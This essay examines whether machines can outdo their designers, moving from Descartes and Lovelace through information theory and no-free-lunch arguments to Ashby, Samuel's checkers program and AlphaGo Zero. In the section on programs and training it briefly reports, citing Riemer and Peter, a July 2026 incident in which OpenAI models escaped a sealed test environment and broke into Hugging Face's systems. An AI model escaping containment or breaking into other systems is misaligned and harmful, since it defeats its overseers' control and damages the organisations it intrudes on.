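# Can Machines Exceed the People Who Build Them, and Can Tools Evolve Without Being Alive?

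## The two arguments and what they claim

People were arguing about whether a machine could be more intelligent than its makers before anyone had built an electronic computer. Two arguments against the possibility have lasted. The first is that a machine contains only what its designer put into it, so it can at best equal the designer. The second is that life rose from single cells to human minds through evolution, and only living things evolve, so a tool gets better only when a person makes it better.

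Both arguments draw on ordinary experience. *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, an undated essay by Kevin Kelly in The Technium, traces the feeling that a creation must be less than its creator to examples such as puppets that do not breathe and statues that do not reproduce. Kelly also lists counterexamples, such as children who outdo their parents and machines that run faster and see further than the people who made them. The arguments therefore need more than this feeling to support them.

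### The arguments in premise form

The designer-limit claim is the claim that an artifact cannot exceed the intelligence of whoever designed it. The argument for it runs:

1. Every ability a machine has, it has from its designer.
2. Nobody can give an ability that he or she lacks, or give more of it than he or she has.
3. So no machine has an ability that its designer lacks, or more of any ability than its designer has.

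The life-only claim is the claim that only living things evolve, so tools cannot. The argument that uses it against machines runs:

1. A machine starts out no better than its designer, and could pass the designer only by evolving.
2. Only living things evolve.
3. Machines are not alive.
4. So machines do not evolve, and no machine can pass its designer.

Both arguments are valid, so anyone who accepts their premises must accept their conclusions. But the life-only argument depends on the designer-limit argument, because its first premise assumes that a machine starts at or below its designer's level, which is what the designer-limit argument is meant to prove. If a machine can be better than its designer when it is first built, it doesn't need to evolve to surpass its designer, even if only living things can evolve.

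### Where the arguments come from

The best-known philosophical version of the principle that nothing gives what it lacks appears in the third of René Descartes's *Meditations* (1641). Descartes held that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect, because any surplus in the effect would have come from nothing. He concluded that the more perfect cannot come from the less perfect, and used this to argue that God exists. He found in himself the idea of an infinite being, judged himself too limited to have produced it, and concluded that such a being must exist. In the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), he gave the example of a man who has the idea of a very ingenious machine. The man may have seen such a machine somewhere, learned mechanics thoroughly, or had the talent to invent it, but Descartes argued that the source of the idea, whichever it was, must have contained the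 ingenuity.

This does not fully support the designer-limit claim. Descartes was writing about the *total* cause of a thing, and a designer is seldom the total cause of a machine, which also depends on its materials and on whatever it takes in after the designer has finished it. "Reality" in his sense is also a matter of rank, with infinite substances above finite ones and substances above their properties. A person and a machine are both finite, so the ranking does not settle which of them can play better chess. Only the looser corollary about perfection does that, and children are an awkward case for it. Descartes replied that parents do not make their child's mind, but only arrange the matter that houses it. Someone who thinks that minds arose by natural means cannot give that reply. Kelly describes the remaining choice as uncomfortable: either evolution, which he calls a very dumb process,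 produced an intelligence that it did not have, or a greater intelligence was behind it all along.

The other half of the argument, that a machine has only what its designer gave it, is usually traced to Ada Lovelace. Her *Notes* to *A Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage* (1843) explained a programmable mechanical computer that Babbage had designed but never completed. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the Engine does not pretend to originate anything and can do whatever people know how to order it to do. The remark is narrower than its later fame suggests. A few pages earlier, she had stressed that the Engine could work out a formula nobody had worked out before, as long as somebody knew the series of operations. Her example was the motion of the moon. Astronomers had published rival values for about 295 coefficients, of which fourteen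 differed even in sign and only 101 agreed exactly. She expected the Engine to remove the errors of calculation. Lovelace therefore thought the machine would do better than skilled people at one task, and the limit she set was on its ability to originate.

Alan Turing, the mathematician who had worked out the theory of universal computing machines in the 1930s, met the designer-limit claim head-on in a report of 1948, *Intelligent Machinery*. Among the objections he listed was that any intelligence in a machine merely reflects the intelligence of its creator. Turing answered that this is rather like crediting a teacher with the discoveries of a pupil. The teacher may take pleasure in the success of the teaching, and may have foreseen in outline what the pupil would do, but does not claim results that he never passed on. The comparison shows how the first premise could fail: a maker can give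 a capacity to learn without giving what the learner later finds out. It leaves a critic room to answer that a pupil arrives with a mind of his or her own, and that whether a machine could have one is the point in dispute. (In the same years John von Neumann was putting the designer-limit intuition in terms of complexity, for machines that build other machines.)

Two years later, Turing returned to the subject in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He discussed the popular version of Lovelace's remark, that a machine can *only* do what we know how to order it to do, and pointed out in a footnote that she did not write "only". He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the machines she knew of gave her no reason to expect originality, but added that this did not show they lacked it. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could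 have imitated any other digital machine, including one capable of originality, if such a machine is possible.

Turing then addressed the complaint that machines never take us by surprise. He wrote that they often surprised him, largely because his calculations of what they would do were hurried and careless. This is weak evidence of ability, since a coin can surprise the person who tosses it, and Turing expected his critic to say that the surprise reflects no credit on the machine. His diagnosis of the complaint is much stronger. He argued that people assume a mind has all the consequences of a fact as soon as it has the fact, and so they see no merit in merely working consequences out. That assumption is false of every human being. A person can know all the rules of chess without knowing the best move, and a machine that finds the move has supplied something that the person who typed in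 the rules did not have. In the same paper, Turing proposed a machine that learns and remarked that its teacher would often have little idea of what was happening inside it.

### Who holds them now

The designer-limit claim still has defenders. Mind Matters' *AI Ascends — But Not Above Its Teachers* (2025) states it plainly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It argues that these models recombine known ideas and behave entirely within their designers' expectations. The article uses a standard it calls the Lovelace Test and credits to Selmer Bringsjord: a program is creative only if it produces something beyond what its programmers intended or can explain. It offers the solution of a long-open mathematical problem, such as the Riemann Hypothesis, as an indisputable benchmark, and says that no AI had independently solved a major one as of spring 2025. The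 choice of benchmark matters more than that result because it makes the claim refutable.

*Machines cannot take over*, an older list of arguments from Mind Matters, includes the computer scientist Robert J. Marks's comparison of a bigger computer to a bigger truck, which still only hauls things. Marks also says that a Turing machine of the 1930s could in principle have done everything today's computers do. This second claim is standard theory, but it only compares computers with one another. To draw a conclusion about designers, Marks would also need the premise that people can do something no computation can, and Turing had already observed that people state this without proof. The list also attributes to the software engineer François Chollet the view that no intelligence can design one greater than itself.

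*AI can only find answers that exist to be found*, an essay posted on an online forum, concedes much more. It argues that intelligence is search, and that a search can return only answers that already exist. It concludes that machines will beat people badly at any task with a defined space of answers, but will have no advantage where nobody knows that the space exists. The premise seems reasonable, but it also holds for people, since human mathematicians too have only ever proved things that are true.

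A founding text is harder to find for the life-only argument, and related arguments today tend to be more careful than its bare version. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue that human intelligence is inseparable from being a living body with needs, that machines are doing "exactly what we built them to do", and that every improvement in a model remains part of a training or engineering loop that people start. They do not assert that only living things evolve, but they attribute improvements in models to people and tie human intelligence to life, and the life-only argument combines these two ideas.

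### Programs, models and training

Much of the dispute depends on what it means to "put" something into a machine, and that has changed since Lovelace's time.

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out in order. Turing's example of an instruction was to add the number stored in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in position 4302. Another kind of instruction tells the machine to jump to a different part of the list if a certain position contains zero. This lets a short program repeat steps and take different paths. A person decided on every line of an ordinary program like this.

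A trained model is also a program, but most of what it does depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, that no person chose. People write the code that combines the parameters with an input to produce an output. Training then automatically adjusts the parameters so that the model's outputs score better on a chosen measure.

A model with a single parameter is enough to show the procedure. Suppose that an engineer wants a machine to turn miles into kilometres and does not know the conversion factor. She writes a program that multiplies its input by a number *w*, starts *w* at 1, and supplies one measured example: 5 miles is about 8 kilometres. The model outputs 5, which is 3 too low. A fixed rule now corrects *w*:

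new *w* = old *w* + 0.01 × (right answer − model's answer) × input

The first correction is 0.01 × 3 × 5 = 0.15, so *w* becomes 1.15. The model then outputs 5.75, which is 2.25 too low, and the next correction raises *w* to about 1.26. After twenty rounds, *w* is about 1.598, close to the 1.6 that fits the example. The engineer wrote the rule and chose the example, but she didn't write 1.6 and may not know the value until she looks at *w*.

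A large language model has billions of parameters. In the first stage of training, it is measured mainly on how well it predicts the next piece of a text, over more text than anyone could read. Training is separate from use, and once it ends the parameters normally stay fixed. Riemer and Peter illustrate this with an incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. They write that the model involved was identical before and after the incident. The first premise of the designer-limit argument is easy to accept for a hand-written program, but for a trained model it depends on whether the engineers who supplied the rule, the measure and the examples thereby supplied the 1.6.

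### What "exceed", "creator" and "evolve" mean

A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any of the engineers who designed it. If exceeding a creator means doing better at one task, the designer-limit claim is false, and hardly anyone defends it in this sense. Defenders usually argue that the engineers knew how to multiply and the calculator only carries out their method quickly. That is true of calculators, but it changes the claim from what a machine can do to what method it uses, and nobody wrote down the method a trained model uses.

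A calculator does not exceed its creator in the broader sense of doing better at most intellectual tasks, since it can only do arithmetic. Success at one task is poor evidence of broader ability. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* cites the philosopher Susan Schneider's distinction between "savant" AI and superintelligence, which surpasses people in virtually every domain of interest. The paper argues that excellent performance on one type of task, even an IQ test, does not justify conclusions about others. It also argues that a system's odd errors do not by themselves show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence. Riemer and Peter go further and deny that humans and machines can be ranked on a single scale. If they are right, nobody can say that machines are above us in general or that they must be below us, so their view weakens the claim that machines cannot exceed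 their designers as much as the claim that they can.

The third sense is exceeding the creator at designing successors. According to Mind Matters, Chollet denies that any intelligence can design something greater than itself. If one can, a machine that designs better machines than its creators do might begin a series of ever better machines. Kelly wrote that human minds may be like a frog's, unable to produce a better mind, or may have crossed a threshold above which each mind can make the next. He thought there was no evidence for the second possibility and called belief in it an act of faith.

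"Creator" is just as ambiguous. It can mean one engineer, the team that built the machine, or the whole civilisation whose knowledge went into it. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, object that measuring AI against individual intelligence leaves out something essential about human intelligence. The choice matters a great deal for language models, because their engineers wrote very little of the text the models learn from. The premise that everything in the machine came from its creator is therefore plainly false if the creator is the team. It becomes plausible if the creator is the civilisation, but the conclusion is then much weaker, since a machine could outdo every living person at most intellectual tasks without exceeding its creator. A civilisation that owns calculators also does arithmetic as well as its calculators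 do, so if the creator includes the machines it has made, no machine can exceed it, by definition. A fair comparison sets the machine against the civilisation without that machine.

"Evolve" can loosely mean to change over time, as languages and fashions do. It can also mean to be improved by designers who each start from the last version, as calculators were when they went from brass wheels to silicon. Biologists usually mean something stricter when they explain adaptation by natural selection, which is change in a population caused by heritable differences that affect how many copies each variant leaves. Calculators do not copy themselves, so it is at least unclear whether they evolve in that sense, although Samuel Butler described machines in Darwin's terms as early as 1863.

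The life-only argument works only if "evolve" means the same thing in both premises. "Only living things evolve" is plausible if evolving means natural selection, but false if it means mere change or improvement by designers. "A machine could pass its designer only by evolving" is plausible if evolving means improving by any route. If it means natural selection alone, the premise rules out training as a way to do so, even though training improves a model's parameters without the model reproducing or dying. A defender therefore has to use "evolve" to mean natural selection, and show both that natural selection requires life and that no other process can take a machine past its designer.

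## Whether a program can hold more than its designer put in

The designer-limit claim, on which the life-only argument also depends, gets its strongest support from two mathematical theorems that appear to make it precise. Both theorems are true, but people disagree about what follows from them.

### How much complexity a program can produce

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of zeros and ones x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. A string of a million zeros has a very low K, because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has a K close to a million, because no description of it is much shorter than the record. The conditional version, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y.

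The choice of programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount, since any general-purpose language can imitate any other. No program can compute K for every string, but a search through all programs can find better and better upper bounds, as *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) notes.

Now suppose that a program p runs for t steps, with no input and no randomness, and leaves the string x in memory. Anyone who wants to recreate x needs only p, the number t, and a short instruction to run p for t steps and print the result. Therefore

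K(x) ≤ K(p) + log₂ t + small terms

where log₂ t is roughly the number of bits it takes to write t down. Shane Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), gives a code for whole numbers that needs at most log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t + 1 bits. A machine that had carried out a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10²⁶ steps, and the code for that number takes about 102 bits. All that computing would have added about as much complexity as a thirteen-character password.

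Complexity also doesn't build up in the middle of a long calculation. *On the Holographic Geometry of Deterministic Computation* (2025) proves that every state within a stretch of computation takes only a fixed number of extra bits to specify, given the machine's description and summaries of the stretch's two ends.

Eric Holloway illustrates the bound with a fable in Mind Matters' *Could One Single Machine Invent Everything?* A salesman offers a king a machine that will invent forever. The king's adviser supposes that the shortest recipe for the machine has 100 lines. If the machine makes 1,000 inventions, each with an ingredient that nobody could derive from the others, the shortest recipe for all of them has at least 1,000 lines. But the machine's recipe produces them all in 100 lines, which is a contradiction. Holloway concludes that computers "can never originate, they only regurgitate",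 and that the human mind cannot be a computer program.

The argument depends on what counts as new. A short program that prints the prime numbers keeps producing numbers that are not yet on its list, and all of them follow from the same few lines. Holloway's adviser sets a much stricter test, that no amount of work could derive one invention from the rest. Most human inventions would probably fail that test too. The salesman had also said that his machine used quantum randomness, and the 100 lines leave out that input. A tiny program that prints a million coin tosses has enormously complex but useless output, which shows that K has little to do with invention. The cyberneticians Ross Ashby and Julian Bigelow argued over what randomness can do for a machine.

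### How much a machine can carry about the world

The other theorem is the data-processing inequality. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and the mutual information I(X;Y) is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. If X affects Z only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Suppose X is the toss of a fair coin, and a witness Y reports it correctly 90 per cent of the time. The report carries roughly 0.53 bits of information about the toss. A clerk Z, who hears only the witness, writes the report down correctly 90 per cent of the time. The clerk's note then matches the coin 82 per cent of the time and carries about 0.32 bits. A perfect clerk would preserve all 0.53 bits, but no clerk could write a note that carried more information about the toss.

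If X is the world, Y is what the designer knows and Z is the machine, then a machine whose only contact with the world is through its designer cannot carry more information about the world than the designer supplied. This is the best version of the designer-limit claim, and the limit is real. But it is not yet a limit on intelligence, because two people with the same information can differ greatly in what they can do with it.

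### The noughts-and-crosses table

Noughts and crosses shows the difference on a small scale. A programmer who knows the rules but plays badly can write a function that gives every position a value. If X has three in a row the value is +1, if O has three in a row it is −1, and if the board is full with no winner it is 0. For an unfinished game, the function tries each legal move, calls itself to find the value of the resulting position, and keeps the highest value if X is to move or the lowest if O is. This takes about a dozen lines. With one more line to record the best move, the program produces a complete table of best moves for the 4,520 unfinished positions.

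The table contains facts that the programmer may never have suspected. If X opens in a corner, O has to reply in the centre, because the other seven replies all lose against perfect play. If X opens in the centre, O has to take a corner.

A table that lists one of nine squares for each of the 4,520 positions takes about 14,000 bits. The code that generates it might take 3,000, so the table's Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than that. K(table|code) is close to zero, which means the program has added almost no information. Yet it now plays perfectly, which its author could not do.

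A defender will answer that the table was already implicit in the rules, so the programmer did put it in. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) gives this some support by proving that any notion of one object determining another must agree with conditional Kolmogorov complexity, up to logarithmic terms, if it meets three natural requirements, such as being effective and respecting counting. By that measure, the code determines the table completely. But then "put in" means only "determined", and Turing's point about facts and their consequences applies, because the programmer had the rules without having the table. A poor player has still given a machine perfect play, which the designer-limit argument ruled out.

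Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, attribute the problem to an assumption in both theorems. Kolmogorov complexity and mutual information are defined without regard to how much computation is needed, so anyone who has a set of rules is counted as already having all its consequences. Cryptography shows why this is unrealistic. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret key into a long string with low Kolmogorov complexity. But if good generators exist, as cryptographers believe, nobody without the key can tell the string from coin tosses in any reasonable time.

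Finzi and colleagues' main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against copies of itself. The rules and learning procedure are short, and AlphaZero used no human games, so the two classical measures imply that it learned almost nothing. Yet the trained models are large and play better than any person. Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and they argue that computation can increase it. They may have designed epiplexity to give this answer, as a critic could object, but that would not support the designer-limit claim, which was about ability, because neither classical measure is a measure of ability.

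### Machines that take in data of their own

So far the machine has been sealed off. Once a program also reads data d, the bound becomes

K(x) ≤ K(p) + K(d) + log₂ t + small terms

and the designer is responsible only for K(p). A ten-line program that reads a thermometer every hour will hold 8,760 readings after a year, and they contain information about the weather that its author never had. The data-processing inequality still holds, but it no longer limits the machine to what the designer knew, because the world now reaches the machine by a second route.

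A thermometer log has no intelligence, but a learning program can turn data into ability. In the example of miles and kilometres, the engineer supplied the correction rule, and the 1.6 came from the measured distances. The same rule would have settled near 7 if 5 units on one scale had equalled 35 on another.

The inequality therefore limits a language model trained only on text to the information in that text, not to what its engineers know. If the creator is the civilisation that wrote the text, this does limit what the model can hold about the world, but the limit is very high. For example, if one paper reports that A causes B, another reports that B causes C, and nobody has read both, the text contains the link from A to C although no person knows it. The limit also no longer applies once a machine can read instruments or run experiments.

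With the same correction, Holloway's conclusion about people no longer follows. People take in data from birth, so even if their minds were programs, their originality would not show that they are exempt from the bound. The bound also does not rule out one machine building another with more parts or a more intricate structure, as von Neumann's constructor does.

### No free lunch

A defender can fall back on the learning rule. Data do nothing by themselves, and somebody had to decide how the machine would learn from them. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a result that seems to make this decision carry all the weight. They considered problems in which each point of a finite set has a hidden value, and an algorithm inspects one new point at a time, choosing it in the light of the values it has already seen. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any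 number of inspections m, and any sequence of observed values d,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum runs over every possible problem f, meaning every way of assigning values to the points. Averaged over all of these problems, every algorithm performs equally well, and none beats blind guessing.

Suppose three closed boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, so there are eight possible arrangements, and an algorithm may open two boxes to look for a 1. It fails only when both contain 0, which happens in two of the eight arrangements. No rule for choosing the boxes can succeed in more than six, because opening one box gives no information about the others. Wolpert and Macready point out that, averaged in the same way over all possible arrangements of values, a method that climbs towards higher values is no better at finding a maximum than one that descends.

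The theorem is narrower than its name suggests. It measures algorithms by the number of inspections they make, not by computing time, and it applies only to algorithms that treat the problem as a black box. It therefore doesn't apply to the noughts-and-crosses program, which works out the values from the rules of the game.

In *Conservation of Information in Search*, Dembski and Marks (2009) used results of this kind to argue that the programmer is responsible for a search's success. William Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, and Marks is the computer scientist who compared a bigger computer to a bigger truck. Their example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. Eight different guesses have a probability p = 8/100,000 of opening it, and they measure the difficulty as −log₂ p, or 13.6 bits. If the searcher knows that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations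 remain, so the probability q rises to 8/3,125 and the difficulty falls to 8.6 bits. They call the difference, log₂(q/p) = 5 bits, active information. They write that it comes from the programmer, who builds knowledge of the problem into the search, and does not "magically materialize."

Dembski and Marks (2010) considered where this help comes from in *The Search for a Search*. According to Mind Matters (2025), they argue that finding the right instructions is at least as hard as the original search, so the difficulty only moves to an earlier stage. In *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, Dembski presents this as a law of nature in the spirit of the second law of thermodynamics, and argues that searches only redistribute existing information.

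The mathematician Olle Häggström had already answered an earlier version of this argument, in which Dembski used the no-free-lunch theorems against Darwin. In *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005), Häggström showed that averaging over all possible problems is the same as filling in every value independently at random. The theorem therefore describes a search like looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled, face-down pack, where no method of turning over cards finds it faster than any other.

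In the living world, by contrast, genomes that differ slightly usually have similar fitness, and this clustering lets a step-by-step search succeed. If fitness were assigned at random, changing one letter in a healthy person's DNA would be as disastrous as writing a new genome from scratch, and Häggström remarks that we would all be dead, given the human mutation rate.

Dembski fell back on the claim that any such structure must come from a designer. Häggström replied that there was never a reason to expect complete disorder. Scientists rarely find that a uniform distribution over all possibilities is a good model of anything physical, and they widely accept that similar causes tend to have similar effects.

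Häggström's reply is decisive against using the theorem to rule out evolution, but it does not fully answer the argument about programmers. Wolpert and Macready granted that no practitioner faces all possible problems equally often. They added that the existence of structure in the problems does not by itself justify a particular algorithm, because someone has to know that structure and choose an algorithm that reflects it. So a designer has to contribute something that fits the world.

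The main question is how much the designer has to put in, and it may be very little. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share much of their structure and tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity, and that a general preference for simple explanations is enough to learn from such data. A designer can build in that preference without knowing any of the answers the machine will find.

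Active information measures how much better a search does than random guessing, not how much the programmer knew. In noughts and crosses, O has eight possible replies to a corner opening and only one is safe, so finding it by random guessing has a difficulty of 3 bits. The noughts-and-crosses program always finds the safe reply, so it has 3 bits of active information about it, even if its programmer didn't know which reply was safe. Dembski and Marks's own examples include a safe-cracker who listens to the tumblers. The safe-cracker knows how locks work but gets the combination from the lock.

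The 2025 summary in Mind Matters in effect allows for this, since it requires only that a successful system "contain, or have access to" the information it needs. If access is enough, the law holds for every machine that learns from the world but doesn't limit these machines to what their designers knew. A participant in the forum thread *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2* describes a sceptic who insisted that a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects candidate solutions, was only repeating what its programmers had put in, but who failed to find the solution that the algorithm found. This is only an anecdote, but it casts some doubt on the claim that the answer was in the program all along.

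### Legg's theorem on powerful predictors

One theorem does set a limit on simple designs. Legg studied programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next digit. He allowed them unlimited time, memory and data, and counted a program as having learned a sequence if it eventually stopped making mistakes. He proved that any predictor able to learn *every* computable sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n.

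For any predictor p, the proof constructs a sequence that p gets wrong at every digit. Each digit is the opposite of what p would guess after seeing the previous ones. A program to generate this sequence needs only p and an instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have complexity above n, and so p must have complexity of at least about n.

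A 1,000-bit program thus cannot learn every sequence of complexity 2,000. But a simple program can learn some sequences that are far more complex than itself. A program that always guesses 0 will eventually succeed on any sequence that ends in an endless run of zeros, however complicated its beginning. A slightly better program can learn any repeating pattern, including a repeated block of a million random digits. The theorem is about a predictor and the sequences it predicts, not its designer, so it gives no reason why a designer should do better than the machine.

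A simple program cannot escape the limit just by becoming more complex as it watches the sequence. Legg's definition already lets the predictor use everything it has seen, and he proved that there are individual sequences that only complex predictors can learn. The extra complexity these predictors need is special information that cannot be learned from the sequence. In principle, a machine could get this information from somewhere other than the sequence or its designer, but the extra bits must be the right ones. A million random bits from a Geiger counter would make a machine more complex but no better at predicting. Legg's recipe for a predictor that can learn everything up to complexity n uses the exact number of programs up to that length that produce output forever, and no general procedure can compute that number.

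In practice, the limit matters less than this suggests, because the sequences that a simple program cannot learn are practically impossible to compute. Legg showed that one fixed, simple program learns every sequence whose first n digits some program can generate in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. At each stage it runs all programs up to a certain length for a limited time, keeps those whose output matches the digits so far, and uses the first of them to guess the next digit. It is far too slow to be useful, but it shows that for sequences within this very generous time limit, the obstacle is computing time and not a shortage of information from the designer. Legg's main theorem has counterparts that take computing time into account, so with limited time a simple design again cannot learn everything.

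Legg also showed that above some threshold of complexity, nobody can prove that a given predictor learns everything up to that complexity, even when it does. This holds in any consistent formal system rich enough to express the claim. He estimated that for reasonable choices the threshold is around 1,000 bits, about a couple of lines of text. Designers therefore cannot rely on theory to derive very general predictors, and he concluded that beyond some point their work must become mainly experimental.

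## How search and learning find what the designer does not know

In 1952, the British psychiatrist and cyberneticist Ross Ashby published the paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* He argued that it could if it learned from its own games. According to the Principia Cybernetica Web entry *Intelligence Amplification*, a program can be no better than its programmer if the programmer lists all the good moves, but it can come to choose better than the programmer if it tries alternatives and remembers which of them succeeded.

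Ashby's proposal was to let a random process vary the machine's play, and to let wins and losses correct the variations. Many of them would be moves that the designer had never considered. Computer scientists call this method generate-and-test, and its simplest form is a loop:

1. Make a candidate solution, at random or by changing an earlier one.
2. Apply a test that gives the candidate a score.
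3. Keep the candidate if it scores better than the best so far, and return to step 1.

Ashby defended the idea that year at one of the Macy conferences, where the early cyberneticians met. Julian Bigelow, the engineer who had built von Neumann's computer at Princeton, and Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer at MIT, objected that randomness adds no information.

They were right about the random process. Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), reprinted in the chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* of his collected writings, later illustrated why. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 takes 73 binary digits in a suitable code. If each left or right turn of a colliding air molecule counts as a digit, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. But they produce false variants just as readily. A child who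 doodles at random will do the same, and becomes a mathematician by learning to reject the false ones.

The information therefore comes from the test signal, which is whatever indicates which attempt was better. A lost game provides evidence about chess that did not have to be in the designer or the random process. The introduction to Ashby's chapter describes the true designer of such a machine as the combination of its builder and the environment that sends it information.

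### How much a test signal is worth

Suppose someone hides a string of twenty digits, each a zero or a one, and a program has to find it. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible strings. If each guess returns only "right" or "wrong", a wrong guess rules out only one string, and the program may have to try them all.

If the test returns the number of correct digits, the program needs at most 21 evaluations. It tests any string, flips the first digit and tests again. The count goes up if the new digit is right and down if the old one was. The program then does the same for the other nineteen digits.

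The programmer knows equally little about the string in both cases, and only the test differs. The first "wrong" from the coarse test gives about 0.0000014 bits of information, while each flip under the finer test shows what one digit should be.

Many tests can be set up without knowing the answer. The finer test in this puzzle is an exception, and a defender of the designer-limit claim can point out that whoever set it up must have known the string. But a plant breeder can weigh a harvest without knowing which genes raised the yield. Other answers are easier to check than to find. Turing gave the example of a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A programmer can write the check without knowing which number will pass, and a program that tries each number from 51 upward reaches the answer, 81, on its thirty-first attempt.

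Ashby described this as an amplification of selection. If he decides to telephone a plumber called Green rather than one called Brown, he makes a one-bit choice. His secretary then picks Green's number out of 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits. He compared the designer to a stoker, who supplies a little muscle power and sets every wheel in a factory turning. The extra energy comes from the coal rather than the stoker, just as the extra bits come from the directory rather than from Ashby. He accepted this kind of limit in *What is an intelligent machine?*, where he wrote that people and machines alike can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information.

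A search can be much faster if parts of a solution can be tested separately. Ashby imagined a problem with 1,000 components and 100 settings for each. No conceivable machine could test all 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. If each component can be tested on its own, 100,000 trials are enough, and at one a second they take a little over a day. Ashby thought many social and economic problems would break up into partly independent pieces. He considered chess unusually awkward, because moving a rook by one square can abruptly change the value of a position.

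Ashby had already built a machine that worked by random trial, the Homeostat. It had four interconnected boxes of electrical components and four needles that were supposed to rest near the centre. When the needles strayed, the machine used a table of random numbers to change its own settings until the needles settled there again. Ashby supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings, and the machine had to find one that worked. Centring four needles is a very modest skill, but he had not worked out in advance which settings would achieve it.

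### From Turing's child machine to Samuel's checkers program

Turing had arrived at a similar plan in 1950 by estimating the work needed to program an adult mind directly. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that about sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. He suggested programming a child's mind instead, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then educating it.

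Part of the machine's education would consist of rewards and punishments. A reward makes the machine more likely to repeat what it has just done, and a punishment makes it less likely. Turing saw that this conveys very little, because if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem this way, by guessing the words and being hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to give orders in a symbolic language as well.

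The design of the child machine would also come from trial and error. Turing compared its structure to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it. He taught one such machine a few things, but his teaching method was too unorthodox for him to consider the experiment a real success.

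Turing also dealt with an apparent paradox. If a machine's rules completely describe how it will behave, it seems unable to change them by learning. He answered that the rules that change are lesser ones that are valid only temporarily. In the example of miles and kilometres, *w* changes while the rule for correcting it stays the same.

Arthur Samuel of IBM used learning to produce a program that could beat its author at checkers, the game known in Britain as draughts. A complete table of best moves, like the one for noughts and crosses, was far out of reach. As Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) points out, checkers and chess had no complete theory, and players relied on incomplete evaluations of a position. (Wiener and Samuel later disagreed about what such programs imply for human control.)

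Samuel described his program in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). It looked a few moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score:

score = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The features were measurements such as how many moves a player had available. Samuel listed 38 of them, and the program used 16 at a time. He did not specify their weights, or even whether a feature was good or bad for the player. He fixed only the value of having more pieces than the opponent, to give the program's learning a direction.

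The program found the other weights by comparing two scores for the same position. It calculated the first directly and the second by searching several moves ahead. The second score was usually more reliable, so the program adjusted the weights to bring the first closer to it. One copy of the program, Alpha, learned in this way while playing against another copy, Beta, whose weights stayed fixed during the game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, a large arbitrary change to its weights let it start again from a different point.

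Samuel reported that after only eight or ten hours of play, the computer could learn to play a better game than the person who wrote its program. One amateur is a low standard, and the program was still well below the best human players. But the result contradicts the claim that a machine cannot exceed its designer, for one task and one creator. A defender of the claim could reply that Samuel had chosen the features, so the program only learned how to weigh considerations he had already thought of.

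### Self-play without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned to play Go without that help. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board and try to surround territory. An earlier version, AlphaGo, learned first from human games and then beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and random parameters, and its designers gave it no human games or list of features.

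A neural network took in the position and produced two things: a probability p(a) for each possible move a, and an estimate v of who would win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before each move, a search used the network to explore 1,600 continuations. The share of the search devoted to each move, π(a), was normally a better guide than the network's first impression. The program chose a move accordingly, and at the end of the game it recorded the result z as +1 or −1. Training then adjusted the parameters to reduce

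(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

together with a small penalty on large parameters. The first part becomes smaller as the network gets better at predicting the winner. The second becomes smaller as its first impressions come closer to what the search concluded. A better network then made the next search better, and the cycle repeated.

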